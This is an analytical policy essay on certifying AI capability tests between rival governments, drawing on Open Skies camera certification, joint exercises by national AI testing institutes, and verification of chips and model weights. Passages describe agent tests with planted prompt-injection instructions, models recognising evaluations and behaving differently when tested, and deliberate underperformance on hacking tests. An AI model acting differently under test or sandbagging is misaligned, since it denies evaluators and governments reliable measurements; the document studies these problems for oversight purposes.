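CAIS's check on its own setup comes closest to a reference run. Before trusting its results, CAIS tried to reproduce the scores OpenAI published for three versions of GPT-5.4. It got 54.7% against a published 57.7%, 50.7% against 54.4%, and 52.1% against 52.4%. Chance alone or a small difference in setup might explain gaps of 3 or 4 points between single runs. CAIS could accept that uncertainty because it was only checking its own work, but rival governments would want to agree beforehand on how large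 a gap counts as a failure.

One reference model would not be enough. When Jain closed off the web and the project records, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro, while the newer Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points. A harness with that leak would have passed a check that used only the older model, because the older model hardly exploited it. The reference set would therefore need at least one model close to the strongest available, and the parties would have to replace it every few months. This would be difficult because many of the strongest models cannot be downloaded. The inspectors at Fürstenfeldbruck took a comparable precaution by also having two aircraft fly above and below the expected minimum height.

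Two checks that take less work could accompany the reference runs. For every task, the known correct solution should pass and an empty answer should fail. The first would expose many tasks that a faulty environment makes unsolvable, and the second would catch some of the most lenient scoring rules.

### How many tasks would be enough?

Scores vary even between perfect copies of a harness, so the parties would have to know how much variation to expect before accusing each other. Suppose two honest laboratories use the same certified harness to test a model that solves about half the tasks in a large pool, and each draws its own 100 independent tasks from that pool. The standard error of each laboratory's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The errors are independent, so the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The two scores will differ by 10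 points or more in about 18% of such comparisons.

To fix the difference to within 5 points at 95% confidence, each laboratory needs n tasks, where

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / n) = 0.05

This gives about 770 tasks each, and few sets of difficult tasks are that large. Cybench, one of the two sets of hacking tasks that Seah and colleagues describe, has 40.

The laboratories' results will usually differ much less if both run the same tasks. Most of the variation comes from which tasks each laboratory happened to draw, because some tasks are easy for the model and others are too hard for it. Suppose the model always solves 40 of the 100 tasks, never solves another 40, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 20. If both laboratories run this set, their results can differ only on those 20. The standard error of the difference falls to √(2 × 20 × 0.25) / 100, or about 3 points. The table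 compares this design with others, all using tasks with the same mix of difficulty.

| What each laboratory runs | Standard error of the difference | 95% of differences fall within |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks of its own, one attempt each | 7.1 points | 14 points |
| 100 tasks of its own, ten attempts each | 6.4 points | 13 points |
| 770 tasks of its own, one attempt each | 2.5 points | 5 points |
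| The same 100 tasks, one attempt each | 3.2 points | 6 points |
| The same 100 tasks, ten attempts each | 1.0 point | 2 points |

Repeating the attempts greatly reduces the difference between laboratories' results if they use the same tasks, but hardly reduces it if they use different ones. With this mix of tasks, a shared set of about 154 would bring the difference to within 5 points in a single run.

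The mix is invented, but the same effect occurs in real tests. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their setups ten times on the same 500 tasks. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, compared with the roughly 2.1 points expected if every run had drawn 500 fresh tasks. Across all setups, the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and it did not shrink when they set the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model give the same answer every time. They calculate that with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs 9 runs of each system to detect a 2-point difference reliably and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

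These calculations account only for chance. If one laboratory's computers have more memory than the other's, more runs will measure the resulting bias more precisely but won't remove it. Sharing tasks also hides faults common to both laboratories. Two laboratories might agree to within a point on the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro and both be wrong about the 30% that are broken. Similar tasks are also a problem, because 100 tasks from five software projects may provide much less information than 100 unrelated ones. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST publication, use statistical models that separate the sources of variation and estimate each task's difficulty, which would help a joint commission decide whether a gap in scores came from the tasks or from the laboratory.

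A commission could then set a tolerance for reference runs, as the members of Open Skies did for cameras. Five points would be reasonable for a shared set of 150 tasks with a mix of difficulty like the one above. A laboratory whose result fell outside the tolerance would have to find the cause and repeat the run before it tested anything else.

### Where an AI test differs from a camera

Open Skies inspectors only had to enforce a limit on image sharpness, and did not need to know the best picture a camera could take. But testers looking for dangerous abilities want to find the most a model can do, and nobody knows what that is. A test with a certified harness can only establish a minimum for what the model can do.

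Freezing the harness makes this worse. If governments had certified the official ARC-AGI-3 harness in the spring of 2026, their testers would have had to report 13.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, even though changing two settings would have almost tripled the score. But without a frozen harness, scores from different laboratories are not comparable. The parties could run two tests, the first with the frozen harness. In the second, each party could use any scaffold as long as it gave the others the code afterwards, and the highest score the others could reproduce would count. ARC Prize similarly reports results from both of its harnesses side by side, with clear labels.

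The best scaffold may also contain parts that foreign inspectors can't examine. The Provider Adapter keeps Astra's reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. The treaty avoided this problem by allowing only sensors that every member could buy.

AI tests also have no agreed unit. At a resolution of 30 cm, an analyst could usually tell a tank from a truck, whichever member's camera took the image. A score of 50% on a set of hacking tasks means only that the model solved half of them, and a government can't infer from it which real networks the model could break into. METR's time horizon comes nearest to a unit, because an hour of skilled work means roughly the same thing in any country. But its values depend on METR's particular tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show the problem that arises when a model becomes too capable for them.

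AI test tasks lose their value once the people who train the model have seen them, whereas a camera calibration target can stand in an open field because studying it does not improve the camera's resolution. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI paid for their development and has exclusive access to some of them. A rival government would be unlikely to accept such an arrangement. According to PYMNTS, the American standards institute has begun testing models on data that their developers have not seen. This works as long as everyone trusts the institute to keep the data secret.

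Alternatively, each rival could write half of the tasks and give the other cryptographic hashes of the sealed files before the test. After the test, each would open its files so the other could check that no tasks had been swapped and dispute any it considered unfair. The parties would then have to discard all the tasks, because both sides would have seen them.

The parties would have to discard most certified tests before long. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in August 2024. By February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described it as "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after its audit. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison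 notes, and Astra had nearly reached the maximum score by September. Open Skies members, by contrast, spent about four years on the rules for digital cameras alone.

A workable certificate would therefore need two timetables. The parties could certify the parts of the harness that change slowly, such as the isolation, budgets, scoring rules and fingerprinting, as under Annex D, with months of notice and a week of joint inspection. They would need a much quicker procedure for the tasks. As an indication of the work involved, Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks for version 4.0, including two that the latest models always solved and two whose solutions had become public, and repaired another nineteen. With each new set of tasks, the parties would run the reference models on both the old and new sets to tell whether a change in a model's score came from the model or from the tasks.

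## What have governments learned from testing AI models together?

Some governments have already practised parts of this together. Members of the Network, the group of national AI testing bodies, ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and the Singaporean and South Korean institutes ran another, which they reported in January 2026. None of these exercises produced a certificate. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together, and their most useful findings are about how competent testers working in good faith get different scores for the same model.

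### Three laboratories and a maths test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran two public tests on Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about short passages, some of which the passages don't answer. The institutes knew that models had probably come close to mastering both tests, but they were studying the testing procedure, not the model.

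| Institute | GSM8K, problems correct | SQuAD 2.0, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight worked examples in their prompts, but their scores still differed by 6.5 points. The American and British margins of error were only about half a point, so chance could not explain the gap. The three teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found that their harnesses extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The share of problems marked wrong fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the apparent mistakes had come from the harness.

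Institutes that exchanged only their scores could not have found this. Two rivals that did so might have wrongly accused each other of cheating.

The gap on SQuAD 2.0 had a different cause. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The American score was more than nine points higher than the British one. Each team had accurately measured what the model did with a certain amount of elicitation, so there was no error to correct. The institutes reported the spread of scores across approaches, which is probably the best testers can do if they have not fixed the amount of elicitation beforehand. They also discussed writing down their methods before the next test.

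Around the same time, the American and British institutes jointly tested commercial models, including Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their release.

### Safety in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States no longer took part. This time the participants tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages.

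*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, 699 English prompts on violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The institutes then translated the prompts, in full or in part, into nine other languages. Singapore ran all the tests, and each institute marked the answers in languages its staff spoke. A third AI model also marked the answers.

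Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts on their own systems, to see whether the computing environment affected the results. The organisers judged repeated runs in English and Japanese "sufficiently consistent" and based their results on a single run. This standard is looser than the fixed tolerance Open Skies inspectors applied to a camera.

On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. In every language, both models' average results were within about 10 to 15% of their English results, but some categories of test showed larger differences. Against jailbreaks, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, results in English were worse than in the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The choice of language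 therefore affects the result, so a certificate would have to name the languages as well as the prompts.

The AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on 5% or less. Most often, the judge missed answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In one prompt, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human marker thought the detail amounted to helping.

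Human markers were not a perfect standard either. They sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and they applied the laws of different countries. The Canadian institute, which marked the Cantonese answers, found that a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired in 2016. This mattered little, because the participants agreed about most of what a model should refuse. The United States and China would disagree about much more than copyright terms, so a joint test of refusals would be harder for them than a joint test of hacking ability, where the model either finds the password or doesn't.

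### Agents that leak data and commit fraud

The Network's third exercise tested agents rather than chatbots. It had the same nine participants as the second, and UK AISI called it the largest exercise that Network members had run. The Network published the results on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). A full report followed later that year.

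Singapore led the part on data leakage and fraud. Two models worked as agents with simulated tools, such as an email program, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A third group was harmless but easy to mishandle. In one, the user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, and one tweet contained a password.

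Singapore again ran the main tests, while the others translated the tasks and marked the results in their languages. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's marking of the English results. France tried a different model and reworded the judge's instructions. South Korea ran the test five times at each of eleven temperature settings and found no significant effect.

According to the full report by UK AISI and its partners, the larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller model passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. These figures come from single runs, and two percentage points correspond to about three tasks, so small differences between languages mean little.

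The pass rates are also hard to interpret. The smaller model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on the data-leakage tasks. The Canadian team concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi, not more careful. They often failed to operate the translated tools, and so could not carry out the planted instructions. Translators sometimes made this worse by changing a name in a task but not in the tool the task relied on. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. In English, too, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. If a government reported only the pass rate, a model could appear safe because it was incapable or because the test setup was faulty.

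The organisers used two AI judges this time and, after feedback from the second exercise, kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet so they would not influence the human markers. One judge's verdicts differed from the human markers' on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The highest rates were in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. At the average rate of 28%, a judge would differ from the human markers on about 44 of the 156 tasks.

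Some of these errors cancel out in the final score, but not all, because the judges were usually more lenient than people. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter. One judge's output recorded that an agent had begun a harmful task but classified the result as an outright refusal. In another case, the user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified this as an ordinary transfer.

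The human markers also disagreed with one another, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some gave every result a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked doubtful cases "not applicable", which removed those cases from the comparison with the judges.

### Agents that hack

Britain led the cybersecurity part. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two downloadable models, labelled E and F, on the 40 tasks in Cybench and the 79 in an easier set called Intercode. In each task, the model has to find a hidden string of text, as in the practice-server example. To check that their set-ups matched, the three testers first ran the same baseline, with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each tester then varied different settings. Canada, Kenya and South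 Korea helped to analyse the results.

The choice of tasks affected results far more than any setting did. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks. The table shows the effects of the settings, as reported by UK AISI and its partners.

| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
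| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F's changed much less |
| Prompts with extra instructions on reasoning | Scores on Intercode fell by up to 6 points, which was not statistically significant overall |
| One of the main tools removed | Scores fell slightly, but on Intercode the loss of one tool raised token use 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F |
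| More attempts per task | Uncertainty fell up to about five attempts and little after that |

Most of these effects are small compared with the jumps that ARC Prize and OpenAI found on ARC-AGI-3. This may be because Models E and F were not very capable. They reached diminishing returns before one million tokens, but a stronger model might use a larger budget to solve harder tasks. UK AISI warns that a low token limit could hold back more capable models.

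The published report also contains an error. In the detailed results, a high temperature hurts Model E and hardly affects Model F, but the summary at the end swaps the two models, and UK AISI's shorter web version repeats the mistake. The detailed results are almost certainly right, because Model F's other settings already limited how varied its output could be. In an Open Skies certification, a rival with an interest in the result would have read the joint report closely and noticed the error.

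The exercise also measured the share of tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, for which the previous section used an invented figure. Over ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F had mixed results on 45 and Model E on 39. That is about half, compared with a fifth in the invented example. If Model F's chances of success on those 45 tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and two laboratories with identical harnesses each ran it once through Intercode, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 5 points. With ten attempts per task, it would fall to about 1.5.

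Faults in the test environment were common. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's, though such a search also catches harmless messages. In one Intercode task, the prompt referred to a file named "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, every attempt by both models failed, apparently because the test computer could not reach an online file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser. UK AISI and its partners think that stronger models would have worked around most of these problems. If so, the faults distort comparisons between models, because they lower weak models' scores more than strong models' scores.

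The same settings also held back the two models in different ways. The harness let a model give up, and Model F did so in about 40% of its failed runs. Model E hardly ever gave up. It often repeated the same plan until its tokens ran out, and it hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. A tester might improve Model F's results by removing the option to give up, but this would do almost nothing for Model E. Certifying one harness for all models therefore does not guarantee that each is elicited equally well.

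### Singapore and South Korea run the same test

In the Network's second and third exercises, Singapore ran most of the language tests itself, so the exercises gave little evidence about whether two institutes would get the same result. Singapore and South Korea tested this directly, as described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). In each of eleven scenarios, an agent had to do routine office or customer-service work, such as handling a refund, without leaking private data. Each institute ran every scenario ten times on each of three models, in its own environment, for a total of 660 runs.

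The institutes wrote 5 to 15 conditions for correctness and safety for each scenario. They kept the conditions factual, so the judge had to decide, for example, whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". The table gives the share of runs that met every condition and the share of individual conditions that the models met.

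| Model | Runs fully correct and safe: Singapore | South Korea | Correctness conditions met: Singapore | South Korea | Safety conditions met: Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 39.4% | 8.2% | 85.1% | 73.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% |
| B (larger, open) | 13.6% | 2.9% | 68.3% | 58.5% | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| C (smaller, open) | 2.1% | 0% | 33.5% | 7.1% | 63.5% | 59.6% |

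Both institutes ranked the models in the same order. But Model A did everything right in 39.4% of the runs in Singapore and 8.2% in South Korea, a gap far too wide to be due to chance. Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and the scaffold. The two teams worked closely together but deliberately allowed some technical differences, including in prompts and servers, to see their effect.

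The gap is much smaller for individual conditions, at 12 points for correctness and 5 for safety. An all-or-nothing score magnifies such differences. If a run has ten independent conditions, an agent that meets each one 90% of the time will complete about 35% of runs perfectly, while an agent that meets each one 80% of the time will complete only about 11%. Two governments could therefore get similar results on each condition and still report very different rates of perfect runs. If they had agreed to approve only models that got everything right in at least 30% of runs, Model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea. A treaty commission would do better to set its tolerance on the individual conditions, where faults in the set-up are also easier to trace.

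The safety scores are also hard to compare. Model C scored about as well as Model B in South Korea, but 82% of its safety conditions were never tested because it failed before it could have leaked anything. Its score of 59.6% is based on 47 conditions. The institutes reported the 82% figure next to the score. They also excluded runs that exceeded a step limit, including 41 of Model C's 110 runs in South Korea and 13 in Singapore.

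Staff checked a tenth of the runs by hand. They disagreed with the AI judge on 6% of the correctness marks in Singapore and 7% in South Korea, and on 18% of the safety marks in both countries. The narrower conditions seem to have helped, although the sample was small. A common error on safety was that the judge failed an agent for reading private data when the agent had not passed the data to anyone.

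### A rehearsal without rivals

Like the future members of Open Skies during their trial flights and rehearsed certifications, the Network's members corrected their methods as they went. After the second exercise, they began hiding the judges' verdicts from the markers. After the third, in which some agents had identified the setting as a simulation, Singapore and South Korea replaced obviously fake data with more realistic names and addresses. The nearly fivefold difference in the Singapore-Korea result is comparable in kind to the 20% gap between the two calibration targets at Fürstenfeldbruck, but much larger. This comparison, which is an inference, favours the cameras.

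Under the Open Skies Treaty, Russia flew its own aircraft at Fürstenfeldbruck in front of people who had reason to doubt it. In the Network's exercises, nobody tested a rival's model on a question that mattered to either side. China is not a member and has taken part in none of the exercises. The United States is a member but joined only the first, although the testers in the third used American code for Cybench. The institutes used mostly public tasks and reported most of their results under labels such as "Model A", so the developers avoided embarrassment and nobody had a reason to contest a score.

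Unlike Open Skies inspectors, the institutes also did not watch one another work. The Network's teams worked in their own countries and exchanged files, which was enough for allies. A rival would want to rerun the test or have someone in the room, particularly if the tasks were too dangerous to share. Rivals would most want to inspect tests on sensitive subjects such as biological weapons or hacking. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should hold back such material but otherwise disclose as much as they can.

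The Network has since concentrated on written guidance. Around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, it completed the best-practice document that leaves out agents, and it plans to cover agents next. It does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise by December 2026. The Network's guidance is advisory, whereas the OSCC could turn what members learned on trial flights into binding rules.

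Cooperation among the allies has also become less certain. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. That month the British institute said that Anthropic was giving nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was working with the US government and testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. British testers get access through voluntary agreements with the developers, whereas Open Skies members were required to accept one another's flights.

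## What could a state still hide from a certified test?

An Open Skies camera photographed whatever lay in the open beneath the aircraft, whether or not the host had mentioned it, but an AI test measures only the model that the host presents. If the United States and China certified a test harness together, watched each other run it and kept every transcript, each could be confident in the other's score but would not know whether the tested model was the one the other side used.

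A day's warning of an Open Skies route gave the host time to hide tanks but not to move an army. A state hosting an AI test needs much less time to hide a model, because a model is a set of files, and staff can load different files onto the same machines without a witness noticing. Data centres are much harder to hide, because they are large, use a lot of power and hold thousands of specialised chips. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore start with the chips.

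In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem into two tasks: checking that a state's declared uses of AI chips are what it claims, and finding any uses it has not declared. They note that a government could have perfect tests and still be unaware of a hidden model it should run them on. A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it, so a verification scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part. A more exact test harness therefore adds nothing once hiding a model is the easiest way to cheat.

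### Models that nobody declares

The simplest way for a state to avoid a test is not to submit the model. Scher and Thiergart expect that in a contest between states, the most capable models would probably stay inside the organisations that built them, while the public used weaker ones. Outsiders might notice a powerful model in wide economic use, but two important uses, hacking and developing further AI, would be hard for them to detect.

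The proposed remedy is for owners to register their chips and data centres, and for inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could start immediately if governments granted access. They suggest a possible threshold of one megawatt of power, enough for about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That would cover thousands of sites, or even tens of thousands. The threshold has to be low because developers are learning to train one model across many small data centres.

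The inspectors would then need to know what the registered chips were doing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm declared work for only 6.5 million of those, the remaining 700,000 would be enough to run 1,000 chips for 29 days. One such gap is small beside the uses that Baker and colleagues want to police, which involve thousands of chips for several months, but the same gap at ten sites would be enough to run 10,000 chips for 29 days.

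Measuring the confirmed work is the hard part. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so in Scher and Thiergart's example, a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector can't easily tell whether the extra 50% comes from repeated calculations or a hidden job. Baker and colleagues suggest that power meters and other sensors could help, because secret work would make the declared work run slower than expected or the chips use more electricity. They say the methods for interpreting such readings still have unsolved problems.

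None of this finds a data centre that the state has kept off the register, although large buildings are hard to conceal from satellites and suppliers. Baker and colleagues therefore also suggest that governments could protect and reward staff who report violations, interview staff using a narrow, agreed list of questions, and use their own spies. A large AI project involves many potential informants. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for the first Gemini models.

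A state could make a hidden model less likely to be reported by choosing a small, loyal team and watching it closely. If 300 people knew about the model and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 20 people it would be 18%. Baker and colleagues warn that AI systems may soon do much of the work that now requires large teams, but they still treat whistleblowers and interviews as separate layers of verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more doubtful in their Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, and would not let an agreement rest on whistleblowers and interviews alone. Their view seems safer for an agreement between the United States and China, because a Chinese engineer who reported a secret military model would be taking an enormous risk.

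Chip accounting will also become less useful over time, because more chips are made each year and more efficient training methods reduce the number needed to reach a given ability. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification can be used to monitor the most advanced models long enough for governments to understand new abilities and prepare defences, but not to suppress an ability indefinitely.

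### Is the tested model the one in use?

A state could present a weaker or more restricted version of a model and keep the stronger version for its own agencies. It could also present the real model and change it afterwards. The second problem arises even without bad intentions. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and public release.

The main proposal is for testers to fingerprint the files that hold a model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it responds, just as they would fingerprint a certified harness. If the fingerprint of the model in service matched the one in the test report, the two models would have identical weights.

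A fingerprint identifies a file, but the testers also need to know that the test computer is running that file. They could check this with attested hardware, chips that provide evidence of what they run. The operator loads the model into a sealed area of the chip. The chip computes the fingerprint of the weights and the program that runs them, and signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits. An inspector later compares the signed fingerprint from the test with one from the data centre that serves users.

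Scher and Thiergart considered this mostly solved in principle. But when they wrote in late 2024, Nvidia's version worked only on single-chip set-ups, and the largest models run on many chips at once. Nvidia had also not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. A government that has the chips in its own buildings can attack them for years with specialist equipment, and if it extracted the secret key, it could sign a false fingerprint. Harack and colleagues assume that unrestricted physical access will defeat any such protection, so they would have inspectors examine the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

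Rivals would also have to trust whoever made the chips. *Part III* of a study of verification hardware (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) offers a solution that closely resembles the joint certification of a camera, though the comparison is an inference. Small security processors would sit beside each AI chip and check what it did. Two blocs that distrust each other could each design and build one processor to the same specification, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build one of two nested protective enclosures. Duplication might raise the cost of these safeguards from about 5% to 10% of the price of the chip. Representatives of both blocs would watch production, and independent laboratories would take apart a random sample of the finished devices.

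The sample would catch large frauds better than small ones. If the laboratories examined one device in 1,000, their chance of catching at least one compromised device would be 1% if there were ten, 63% if there were 1,000 and 95% if there were 3,000. Aarne and Petrie think a state would need to compromise many chips to train a powerful model in secret, but only a few to alter an existing model, and perhaps just one to copy a model out. Sampling would therefore be a reasonable defence against undeclared training but a poor one against tampering with a tested model.

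A model will fail a fingerprint check whether its operator compressed it to run more cheaply or retrained it for hacking. Scher and Thiergart propose signed audit trails that record each change between the tested version and the one in service. These could show that a model had changed only slightly, and the parties could agree on how much change requires a new test. Even a small change might matter a great deal, so they would have to base that limit on experiments that measure how much such changes affect a score.

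A fingerprint of the weights also does not cover the scaffold, which can affect performance as much as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A state could truthfully show that its agencies used the tested weights while giving those agencies much better tools than the testers had.

Repeat tests could catch some of this without special hardware. A tester who can use the model through its ordinary public service can rerun part of the certified test and see whether the score has changed. Unlike an Open Skies crew, the tester would not have to give notice. For models without a public service, Scher and Thiergart suggest that an auditor might send questions through the accounts of the developer's own staff, so that the operator could not tell the questions from everyday requests.

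Suppose a host sent one request in ten to an undeclared model, and a single check could distinguish it from the declared one. Twenty checks at random times would have an 88% chance of reaching the undeclared model at least once. In practice, each check would need enough tasks to measure a difference. If the test tolerated differences of up to five points, an alteration that raised a hacking score by four would pass. Repeat tests are most useful for models that anyone can download, but even then a state might keep a stronger version to itself.

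### Tasks the model has seen before

Joint certification gives each side a complete copy of the harness, and a developer who has the tasks can train a model on them. If the test checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests, the developer could train it to refuse the ones in the test, though it might still help with similar requests. In a test of hacking ability, ordinary training on the tasks would raise the score, which would help a company advertise its model. A government that wanted to look harmless would have to train the model to do badly instead.

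The obvious remedy is held-out tasks, which testers keep secret. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments make the testing infrastructure open to inspection and keep at least part of the test content secret. A commission could write 300 tasks, put a random half of them in the certified harness and seal the rest. If a model refused 90% of the dangerous requests in the open half but only 70% of those in the sealed half, the 20-point gap would be more than four times its standard error of about 4.5 points, and chance would be very unlikely to explain it. A five-point gap would be only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

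Secret tasks create a new problem for the host, because a tester can use them to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of a tester who secretly checks whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The tester would learn from the result how to hide from the host's weapons. Open Skies protected the host by limiting sensor resolution, but nobody has defined a limit on questions put to a model that would give similar protection.

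A host would therefore want to read the tasks first, but then they would no longer be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest that officials from neutral states could inspect the tasks, or that the parties could develop public programs to check whether a secret test does what its author claims. A host could also refuse a test and accept the resulting suspicion.

The most complete answer in their report is a neutral data centre that the parties build, inspect and guard together. The host's own data centre would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string that identifies exactly which model it is running without revealing the model. The host would then send the encrypted model to the neutral site, where the computers would confirm that it matched the commitment. The other side would send its encrypted tests, and the computers would run them and release only the results, keeping the model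 and the tests secret. This would deal with both substitution and stolen tasks. Harack and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a detailed plan for a site secure enough to hold such material.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also give a misleading result without any deception by its government. In September 2025, OpenAI and the AI evaluator Apollo Research raised the possibility that models behave well in some tests partly because they recognise them as tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be under evaluation in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do.

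The true share may be higher, since a model can notice signs of a test without mentioning them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that leading models, when asked, can tell test transcripts from real use at rates well above chance. It also cites research suggesting that learning about evaluations in training may make models behave more safely, even when they never mention an evaluation.

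Researchers still disagree about how much it matters that a model can recognise a test. Several studies found that awareness of a test changed models' behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied from model to model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. These results are compatible, because a model's remarks about a test may be a poor guide to whether the test influenced it. They do not justify ignoring the problem in a test of refusals or honesty. A test of hacking ability is probably less affected, because a model that steals the hidden password has shown that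 it can, whether or not it recognised the test.

Certification might make it easier for a model to recognize the test. The harness is frozen, and after two governments have studied it for months, descriptions of it could end up in later training data. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents an open tool that measures how easily models identify a given benchmark as a test. It works with any evaluation written for Inspect, the British institute's software, so a joint commission could run it during certification and replace the tasks that looked most artificial.

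Researchers have also trained one model to act differently when tested, then adjusted its internal workings so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Testers would need a rival host's permission to do the same, and the host would probably guard the inner workings of its best model more closely than anything else. Nobody has shown that the technique removes the problem in general.

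### How soon could the remedies work?

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each remedy would take to design and put in place. They assume political commitment comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and count from when that commitment begins. They call this assumption very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures.

| What a state could hide | Remedy | Time needed |
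|---|---|---|
| An undeclared model | Register of chips and data centres | Under 1 year |
| An undeclared model | Accounting for chip use | Under 1 year, with some new technology |
| Any of these gaps | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under 1 year |
| A substituted model | Signed fingerprints from attested hardware | 1–4 years |
| A model altered after the test | Signed audit trails | 1–3 years |
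| A model altered after the test | Repeat tests on the model in service | Under 1 year, where testers can reach it |
| A substituted model, or training on the tasks | Jointly trusted data centre | 1–6 years |
| Abilities that the test failed to bring out | Proof that elicitation was sufficient | 1–5 years, and perhaps impossible for very advanced models |

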